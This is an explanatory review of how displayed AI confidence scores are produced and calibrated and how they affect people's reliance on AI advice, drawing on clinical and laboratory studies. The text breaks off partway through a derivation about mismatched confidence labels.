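# Displayed AI confidence: how it changes reliance on AI advice, and what confidence health and safety uses should require

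## What confidence, calibration and reliance mean, and how studies measure them

Displayed AI confidence is the number, phrase, colour or highlighting that an AI system shows beside an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a dermatologist might run a photograph of a mole through a classifier, a program that assigns each image a label, and see "melanoma, 87%" on the screen. Designers add such numbers hoping that people will follow the software when the number is high and look harder when it is low. Researchers have spent years testing whether people do this. Clinics and regulators also have to decide how high the number should be before anyone acts on it.

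If 87% is read as confidence, it means that this answer has an 87% chance of being correct. A single case can't confirm or refute that, because the mole either is a melanoma or isn't. The number describes all the answers the classifier gives at 87%, about 87 in 100 of which should be correct. Whether they are depends a good deal on where the number came from.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier's confidence score usually starts as an output of the network. The network's last step turns raw scores into positive values that add up to one, and the largest becomes the confidence score. These values look like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they match real frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small older network with a 110-layer one on the same images. The small network's average confidence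 closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They think this likely happens because a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its training score by putting more probability on those answers. Its confidence then keeps rising even when its accuracy on new images does not.

Designers often process the output further before users see it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) showed 12 dermatologists a display much like the one above, with a verdict of melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole) and a percentage. The classifier was right on 81.9% of the images, but the displayed percentage averaged only 65.0%. The team had mapped the raw output for the chosen label onto a range from 0 to 100. With two labels,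 the chosen one always has a raw output of at least 50%, so they presumably stretched 50–100 onto 0–100. If so, a displayed 65% stood for a raw 82.5%, which is close to the classifier's accuracy, and a displayed 87% would stand for 93.5%. A doctor who read the displayed percentage as the probability that the verdict was right would then have underestimated it, even if the network's own probabilities were accurate.

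Some displayed confidence scores are meant to measure something other than the chance that the AI is right. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes a tool that grades head and neck lesions and uses the gap between its two highest probabilities as its confidence score. If such a tool gave carcinoma a probability of 55% and high-grade dysplasia 40%, the score would be 15 points, even though carcinoma is more likely than not by the tool's own figures.

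*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods of three kinds for estimating a language model's confidence. Ten use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. Thirteen put the same question to the model several times and measure agreement, so nine "melanoma" answers out of ten might become 90%. Four ask the model how sure it is. Performance on medical cases was inconsistent, and some methods of this last kind did better than the rest on two datasets but markedly worse on a third. Agreement can also mislead, because a model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer every time and so receive a high confidence score.

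A stated percentage is the easiest of these to obtain, because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it should be trusted least. The model generates the number as it generates any other text, and nothing makes that number match how often its answers are right unless its developers trained it to do so. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers and found the stated figure 25 to 60 percentage points higher. The models tested were weak, answering only 16% to 29% of ten-choice questions correctly, so the gap may be different for better models. The format of the request also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, and in 14% when it answered in words.

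### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The two are easy to confuse. In an invented example that shows the difference, two models each answer 100 cases and get 70 right.

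| Model | Confidence shown | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A's number is nearly useless at the bedside because it is the same for every patient and doesn't help the doctor find the 30 errors. With Model B, 24 of the 30 errors are in the 40% group, so a doctor with time to recheck 40 cases would know to recheck that group.

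The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. As *Beyond AUC* sets out, 0.5 means no discrimination and 1.0 means perfect discrimination. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B about 0.79. (Medical papers mostly use the same statistic for something else, how well a model separates patients who have a disease from patients who don't.)

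Now add a Model C, which gives the same answers as Model B but shows 99% where B shows 90%, and 80% where B shows 40%. Its ranking of cases is identical, so its AUROC is still 0.79, but its numbers are badly inflated. Statisticians usually measure that fault by expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

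$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Models A and B score 0. Model C scores 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.40, or about 0.21. Model C's fault is easier to fix than Model A's, because anyone with a record of past cases can relabel 99% as 90% and 80% as 40%, which turns C into B. Model A gives every answer the same number, so relabelling it can't show which answers to doubt.

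*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that the formula takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which are opposite problems for a doctor. The formula also averages across bins, so a dangerous gap in a small bin may barely change the result. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin.

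A low ECE can result from the same thing that makes Model A unhelpful. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting stated confidence from models that answer questions about medical images. On one benchmark, an existing prompting method reached an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. Their own training method had a much worse ECE, 0.184, but a better AUROC, 0.926. They attribute the prompting method's low ECE to compression, meaning that its confidence values cluster around the model's average accuracy. Someone choosing between the two methods by ECE alone would pick the one whose confidence values are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reverse error is more common in medicine, where researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination, according to *Calibration*, a paper on clinical prediction models.

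Calibration also depends on the setting, and a model that is well calibrated for one group of patients can be poorly calibrated for another. Half of the images in the study by Maron and colleagues were melanomas. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such a set, so that when it shows "melanoma, 87%" it is right 87 times in 100. It is then used in a clinic where one mole in 50 is a melanoma. If melanomas and other moles look the same as before, the odds of melanoma fall by a factor of 49, and an image that the classifier rates at 87% has about a 12% chance of being melanoma.

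A model's calibration on one set of images may not hold on another. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, calibrated melanoma classifiers on one collection of images and tested them on others. On unselected photographs from a veterans' teledermatology service, their main model's expected accuracy was 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. It also assigned about as much confidence to "melanoma" for two skin conditions absent from its training as it did for real melanomas. When the mix of conditions changes, rescaling the model's scores can partly correct the problem. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap*, did this for a model that spreads its probability over 419 skin conditions, using a fifth of the cases from the new clinics. This method requires local cases with known diagnoses, which a clinic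 installing a finished product may not have.

### How studies measure reliance

A well-calibrated confidence score is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. Researchers call this behaviour reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a tool and still follow its advice, so questionnaires about trust are not enough to show whether people rely on a tool. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

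Most experiments measure reliance with a judge-advisor design, which came from research on advice between people (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). The participant (the "judge") answers alone, sees the recommendation of the AI (the "advisor"), and then answers again. The first answer is needed because people can agree with the AI without relying on it, as when a dermatologist had already settled on melanoma before seeing the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used a design of this kind. The design is less realistic, though, because someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it harder than a doctor who sees the image and the AI's verdict together.

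With a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each either right or wrong, every decision falls into one of eight patterns. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, keep the four in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, was right at the start. Over-reliance is the case where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person switched. Under-reliance is the case where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person stayed put. Two rates follow:

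- The adoption rate is the share of correct advice that people take when their own first answer was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.
- The resistance rate is the share of wrong advice that people reject when their own first answer was right. They call it relative self-reliance.

Both rates should be as close to 100% as possible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, would show up as a high adoption rate and a resistance rate near zero.

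In an invented example, doctors make 1,000 decisions between melanoma and nevus. Alone they get 700 right, and the AI gets 800 right. Both are right on 580 and both are wrong on 80. Only the AI is right on 220, and only the doctor is right on 120. The example assumes that doctors never change an answer the AI agrees with, which is very nearly how the dermatologists in the melanoma study behaved. One group of doctors sees only the AI's answer, and another also sees a confidence figure.

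| | Answer only | Answer with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted (of 220) | 88 (40%) | 154 (70%) |
| Wrong advice resisted (of 120) | 102 (85%) | 72 (60%) |
| Right answers given up | 18 | 48 |
| Final answers right (of 1,000) | 770 | 806 |

Showing the confidence figure improves accuracy, with 36 more correct decisions, but it also nearly triples the number of patients whose doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis. This harm is hard to see in the accuracy figure because the AI gives more good advice than bad. As the AI gets better, doctors have fewer chances to be misled by it, so a display that only encourages deference looks more like an improvement. A doctor who copied the AI every time would make 800 correct decisions here but have a resistance rate of zero.

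Real studies show the same kinds of movement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reported on 46 physicians who made 736 decisions with a language model that cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171). Their resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48), so they gave way about a third of the time when the model was wrong and they had been right. The resistance rate rests on only 48 decisions, and its 95% interval runs from 51% to 78%. This rate matters most for safety but usually has the least data behind it, because a good AI rarely errs where people don't.

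The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only which features had influenced the advice. They also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The intervals for both differences were wide, from about one point or less to well over 20, so the direction is better established than the size.

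Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, as the two rates do. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right on a case and the doctor a 60% chance, the doctor should follow the AI, but one time in ten this will be counted as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues propose measuring how often people follow the AI when the two disagree separately from how well they choose when to follow it. In the invented count, doctors who saw only the answer followed the AI in 106 of 340 disagreements, or 31%, and did worse than the AI alone. They followed it too seldom, even though 18 of their errors count as over-reliance. With the confidence figure, they followed it in 59% of disagreements, and most of the gain in accuracy comes from that increase. The objection seems right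 about what a rational person should do, but the two rates are still useful because a clinic needs to know how many correct diagnoses its doctors will give up, whether or not they had good reason to.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of a disease

When a classifier chooses between only two labels, melanoma and nevus, its confidence in its answer equals the probability of melanoma only if the answer is melanoma, as in "melanoma, 87%". "Nevus, 75%" is a fairly confident answer, but it also means a 25% probability of melanoma, and few dermatologists would send a patient home with that risk. Young and colleagues flagged a lesion in the veterans' photographs whenever its melanoma probability passed 20.9%, because at that threshold their model caught about as many melanomas as dermatologists did. A lesion just over the threshold would therefore be flagged even though the model's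 top answer would be "nevus", at 79% confidence.

When an AI chooses among hundreds of possible conditions, its confidence in the top diagnosis is an even weaker guide to the patient's danger. For example, it might label a rash "eczema, 35%" and spread the remaining probability over other mild conditions. Its confidence would be low even though the rash is unlikely to be dangerous.

So there are two thresholds to set. An action threshold is the probability of a condition or hazard above which acting, such as by doing a biopsy or issuing a warning, does more good than harm. A referral threshold is the confidence below which the system refers a case to a person or declines to answer. The mole at "nevus, 75%" calls for action whatever the referral threshold is, while the rash may need a second opinion but no urgent treatment. Good calibration makes both thresholds easier to apply but doesn't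 determine where to set them. Even when a 25% probability is perfectly accurate, someone must still weigh a missed melanoma against an unnecessary biopsy. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, on appendicitis in children, treats the choice of a cut-off as separate from calibration for this reason.

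## Laboratory experiments that show or hide the model's confidence

The most direct way to measure the effect of a confidence score is to give two groups of people the same advice and show the score to only one group. Researchers have mostly done this with paid online participants and tasks that need little training, such as guessing incomes or naming objects in noisy photographs. These experiments isolate the effect of the display well, but they are a weaker guide to what a doctor would do because a wrong answer has little consequence for the participant.

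### Better-placed trust without better answers

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 72 people eight facts about someone in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The model was well calibrated. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each 10-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases came up more often than in ordinary use.

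Participants used the confidence score sensibly. When the model's confidence was above 80%, those who could see the score switched to its prediction much more often than those who couldn't. When it was below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often. Without the score, people switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence. The pattern held even among participants who couldn't yet see the model's prediction when deciding whether to hand a case over to it. But showing the score did not measurably improve the final answers.

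Zhang and colleagues put this down to overlap: the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Some arithmetic shows why overlap matters. Take all the cases in one band of confidence, and let $a$ be the model's accuracy on them and $h$ the participants' own accuracy. Cases that both get right count towards both figures and cancel out, so

$$a - h = P(\text{only the model is right}) - P(\text{only the person is right})$$

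The right-hand side is the net gain from switching to the model's answer every time the two disagree. Switching therefore improves accuracy on average wherever the model is more accurate than the person, even if its confidence is low. In this experiment the model was right on 75% of cases and unaided participants on 65%. The model was more accurate in every confidence band, so a low score gave participants no reason to keep their own answers. They had good reason to switch when the score was high, but on those cases they mostly agreed with the model already.

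The gain can be small, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model is right on 95% of cases in the top band and people on 85%. If people always switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it, rather than never switching, their accuracy in that band would rise by 10 percentage points. Raising the switching rate from 50% to 75% would gain a quarter of that, or 2.5 points, if people choose which disagreements to switch on no better than at random. Since the band holds a fifth of the cases, overall accuracy would rise by half a point, too little to detect with 36 people in each group.

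Showing the model's confidence should help more when people know things the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from one version of the model and telling participants they had done so. This made no clear difference, but the reduced model was only a percentage point less accurate than the full one, so the extra fact can't have given people much advantage.

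Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams drawn from 23 experienced players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations. People and AI had different strengths and did better together than either did alone. But when people and AI disagreed, picking whichever answer the model's confidence favoured did little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon at 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen at 87%. All the teams saw the scores, so the tournaments can't show how hiding them would have changed the players' choices. A score can only change the outcome when the person and the AI disagree, and these results suggest it may discriminate much worse in those cases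 than in the rest. An AUROC calculated over all answers can miss this difference.

Results with newer models are broadly similar. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared showing only an AI's answer with also showing its probability for every option. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT-5 as the adviser, participants scored 48.5% with the answer alone and 47.0% with the probabilities. Those who saw the model's written explanation scored 72.5%. On visual puzzles, participants who saw the probabilities had the highest average score, 60.5%, but did not do significantly better than those who saw the answer alone. Each display had only 20 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

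### Help from a strong classifier, harm from a weak one

The null results might average over cases where the display helps and cases where it hurts. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested this in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* by varying the AI's accuracy. Their 135 participants each sorted 192 photographs, most of them distorted by noise, into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. In a judge-advisor design, each person worked with one of three image classifiers and learned the right answer after every photograph. Classifier A was much less accurate on these images than the average person, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate.

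Without the confidence display, participants saw the classifier's top category in a fixed shade of green. With it, they saw all 16 categories shaded from white to dark green according to the probability the classifier gave each one. The table shows how the display affected the odds that a participant's final answer was correct and that they changed their first answer.

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
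|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | down 23% | up 56% |
| B | no significant change | up 41% |
| C (strongest) | up 14% | down 30% |

Changes in odds look larger than the corresponding changes in accuracy. If people are right 80% of the time without the display, a 23% cut in the odds of a correct answer lowers their accuracy to about 75%, and a 14% rise increases it to about 82%. Advice from all three classifiers still made people's answers more accurate than their first ones, but the display reduced that improvement with the weakest classifier.

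Showing confidence made people change their answers more with the poor classifier and less with the good one, which at first sight is the reverse of what a designer would want. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who can't see confidence rely on how good the AI usually is. With a strong classifier, this would lead them to defer even when they are sure of their own answer and the AI's confidence is low, whereas seeing that confidence would let them keep their answer. With the weak classifier, A, the researchers suspect that the displayed confidence misled people, because A was also the worst calibrated of the three.

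The experiment could not test that explanation, because accuracy and calibration varied together. A weak classifier with well-calibrated confidence might have done no harm. Separating the effects of accuracy and calibration requires showing people deliberately miscalibrated confidence, as later experiments have done.

Along with confidence, the display showed alternative answers that the other group never saw. Someone who switched may have picked the classifier's second choice, so more switching doesn't always mean more reliance on its advice. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 people, and the regression as described adjusts for image noise but not for differences in people's skill. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow. The 14% gain is the less certain of the two accuracy results, because its published interval already starts at 2%.

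### Sets of possible answers

Showing alternatives can be useful in its own right. Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A common form works like this, with invented numbers for a model that labels rashes:

1. Choose how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90%.
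2. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in the model's training, say 99 photographs.
3. Score each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
5. For each new photograph, show every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

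If the model gives eczema 55%, psoriasis 30% and ringworm 10%, the doctor sees "eczema or psoriasis". If it gives eczema 96%, the doctor sees only eczema. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets might contain the right answer 95% of the time for common rashes and 50% of the time for a rare cancer. The guarantee also fails if the clinic's patients differ from those in the 99 photographs.

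People seem to use the size of the set. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared conformal sets, which grow when the model is less sure, with sets that always had the same number of answers. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, although both kinds had the same coverage guarantee. This shows that a varying size carries useful information, but the trial did not test whether a set is better than a single answer with a percentage.

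Sets may not always be the best display. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a set may convey better than a single answer that several labels fit the evidence, but it isn't well defined how a person should best use it. For example, "nevus or melanoma" could mean a 16% chance of melanoma or a 70% chance. A doctor who acts only when the risk passes a threshold needs to know which, and a calibrated probability provides that information. The set may be more useful as a reminder of what to rule out.

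### Gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in the data

A percentage also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Its training data may include few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty), or outcomes may vary a lot even among similar cases (aleatoric uncertainty). The difference ought to matter to someone deciding whose judgement to follow. A local buyer may know more about rural house prices than a model trained on few rural houses. But if prices vary widely even among similar houses, the buyer's own guess is also unreliable, and the model's advice may still be better.

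Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond to this difference in two experiments with 80 participants each. People estimated a house price, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could revise their estimate. The team measured reliance as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the AI's figure that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

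Someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and ends at $260,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. In the first experiment, one group learned that the width of the range came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the other that it came from variability in the data. Both groups gave the advice less weight as the range widened. The difference between their declines was not significant (p = 0.08), though the decline looked steeper in the group told about knowledge gaps, which would be sensible.

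The second experiment gave everyone the overall range. One group also saw separate ratings, from very low to very high, for the two sources. The average weight was 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without them, which is not a reliable difference, and people again responded about equally to both sources. An exploratory analysis found that people rejected advice outright more often when they could see that one of the sources was rated high. It is unknown whether they were right to do so, because Holstein and colleagues measured how far people followed the advice, not whether following it improved their estimates.

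In both experiments, people revised their first estimate much less when it already lay inside the AI's range. This is a problem for display design because greater uncertainty widens the range, making it more likely to include the user's estimate. A very uncertain answer can then look like confirmation of what the user already believed.

A larger experiment found a difference between the sources, but in the other direction. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Displaying either source of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing none, and displaying uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than displaying uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge. If people generally respond this way, their response is roughly the reverse of what it should be, unless they know something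 about the case that the data leave out. One experiment found this difference and two found no significant difference, so it's too early to say that separating the sources helps people decide.

### Using people's responses to decide which cases to automate

If people use good probabilities poorly, a designer might do better to withhold some cases from them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out which cases those would be. They had 1,501 people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, recalibrated against known answers, and could search the web before answering. GPT-4o was a leading language model when the experiment ran in 2024.

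The study measured $V(x)$, the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing the AI's displayed probability $x$ that a statement was true. It compared $V(x)$ with the AI's own accuracy, the share that would be correct if the AI's verdicts stood. For a calibrated AI, that accuracy is the larger of $x$ and $1 - x$. When it puts a statement at 24%, for example, it calls the statement false and is right 76% of the time. Where $V(x)$ is lower than the AI's accuracy, people are making the answers worse.

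When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, people were right about 79% of the time, and at 24%, about 73%. In both cases they would have done better to copy the AI. At 57%, they were right 64% of the time, clearly improving on the AI. People and the AI were equally accurate at 33% and 69%. To get the most correct answers, the system should therefore decide alone when it gives a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, and pass the rest to people along with the probability. This amounts to a referral threshold of just under 70% confidence, set by measuring how people use the probabilities.

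About 2,000 new participants then tested five policies, shown here beside the AI working alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People, every case | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| People, every case | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The exact probability | 74.9% |
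| AI when confident, people otherwise | One average probability for all their cases | 74.7% |
| AI, every case | – | 73.3% |

Accuracy rose by 2.6 points when people no longer handled the cases the AI was confident about. Showing them the AI's probability on the remaining cases then added almost nothing. Three confidence levels worked as well as exact figures, which suggests that simple colour-coded displays may work too, although participants saw the levels as numbers. Participants in the first row got no AI advice at all, so that row does not isolate the effect of hiding confidence.

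People may have done worse than the AI when it was confident because they put in less effort or because they adjusted their own estimates too little towards the AI's. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the loss of effort did little damage and that people adjusted too little mostly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting people's excess faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1. Earlier work found the opposite in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but judged their own skill well.

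People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. Using the same $V(x)$, the team predicted results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web access. Alone, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best mixed policy would refer 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's probability shown, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. For these predictions, the team assumed that people would treat the new model's probabilities as they treated GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested.

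Cohen and colleagues found a similar gain in their visual puzzles. They calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the participant's answer otherwise. Participants who saw those probabilities and decided for themselves were 60.5% accurate. The 69.5% figure may be too high because it was calculated afterwards from the same responses.

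A clinic could use the same method but should set its own threshold. The fact-checking rule treats a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" as equally bad, which would be indefensible for melanoma. Its threshold also reflects the abilities of online volunteers. The threshold would be higher for specialists who beat the AI on more cases, so each group of users would need its own curve.

### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

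Overconfidence may keep people from using good advice, so it matters whether displaying the AI's confidence changes people's confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this with 270 people, using the same kind of income predictions as Zhang and colleagues. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, rating their confidence in each. The AI was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

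During the second round, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third round, when the AI was no longer there. Participants rated their confidence in each answer before seeing the AI's score for that case, so they weren't just copying that score. Whether the AI was an adviser, an equal partner or the decision-maker made no clear difference. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right weakened the shift, and for that group the third round did not differ significantly from the first.

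The shift worsened calibration for most participants: in the second round, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Before participants encountered the AI, the more confident ones tended to be slightly more accurate, but this link had disappeared in the later rounds. Among those who used the AI as an adviser, people with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected correct advice more often and had lower final accuracy, though they also accepted less wrong advice. A display meant to help people judge the AI could therefore make them worse at judging their own accuracy and more likely to reject correct advice.

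The main weakness of the experiment is that every participant saw the AI's confidence. Practice or working with an AI might have changed their self-confidence even without the score. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, so self-confidence did not rise for everyone. But people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give less extreme ones in the next, whatever they are shown. A comparison group that got the same advice without the score would show how much of the shift the score itself causes.

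## Experiments in which the displayed confidence is wrong

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. To separate them, other researchers have simulated an AI. They write its answers in advance, keep its accuracy the same for everyone, and change only the displayed confidence.

### Ten points too low or too high

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. They did this for 10 practice photos and then 30 more. The AI was right on 70% of photos in every group, and people working alone were right on 65.1%. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another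 and 80% in the third, and on individual photos it could be up to 15 points higher or lower. In the first experiment, participants never learned whether any answer was right.

| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
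| 80% | 70% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |

The switching rate apparently counts only photos on which the person and the AI first disagreed. The next two columns are averages per person over the 30 photos. They follow from the published rates if every changed answer was changed to the AI's.

Underconfidence and overconfidence each wiped out about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People with the underconfident AI missed corrections that they would otherwise have made. People with the overconfident AI made no more corrections than those with the calibrated one, so their extra switching only lost them right answers. There may have been few mistakes left for the AI to help correct. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photos, and people working alone would have got about 7 of those 21 wrong. People with the calibrated AI already corrected nearly 6 of these mistakes.

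Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one, recognised it as such. Most thought its confidence was about right, and all three groups reported similar trust in their AI.

In this experiment, "well calibrated" means only that the AI's average confidence matched its overall accuracy. The design did not make the score higher on photos the AI got right, so the 70% group's scores may have been nearly as useless for spotting errors as those of Model A, the invented model that gives every answer the same confidence. The experiment shows that the general level of confidence affects how often people follow advice, but it doesn't show how much people gain from a score that reflects how likely each answer is to be correct.

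### Warning people about it

The second experiment tested whether telling people about their AI's calibration would help. Before the practice photos, participants read that their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned after each practice photo whether they had been right, and at the end they learned how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated.

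The warning hardly helped people's decisions. Those with the overconfident AI switched to its answer 46% of the time, down from 70%. They gave up 1.7 right answers each instead of 3.5, but they also corrected only 4.1 wrong answers instead of 5.6. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not reliably different from the 7.2 points without a warning. People with the underconfident AI had good reason to follow it more once they knew it understated its accuracy, but their switching rate rose only from 40% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Their accuracy rose by 7.0 points. The group with the calibrated AI again gained the most, 12.5 points.

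People with a miscalibrated AI now trusted both its confidence and its answers less, although its accuracy hadn't changed. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge software as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The warning's wording may also have contributed, because its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% score would have put the AI's accuracy at 60%, below their own. But the example can't explain why people with the underconfident AI also trusted its answers less, because adding 20 points should have made them follow it much more.

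### Labels that contradict the answer

Confidence can also be wrong in particular cases while looking reasonable on average. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of such puzzles. The simulated AI was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label matched the outcome, meaning a right answer with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the matching puzzles and by 2 points on the reversed ones.

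Fregosi and colleagues call the matching answers calibrated and the reversed ones miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated AI can give some wrong answers at high confidence. The study varied something closer to discrimination from case to case, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the gap between 20 points and 2 also follows from the definition. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer at a rate $f_H$ when it has high confidence and $f_L$ when it has low confidence, whether or not their own first answer was right. Let $h$ be the chance that the first answer was right, and let half the advice in each set of puzzles be correct. Correct advice then helps only people who were wrong, and wrong advice hurts only people who were right:

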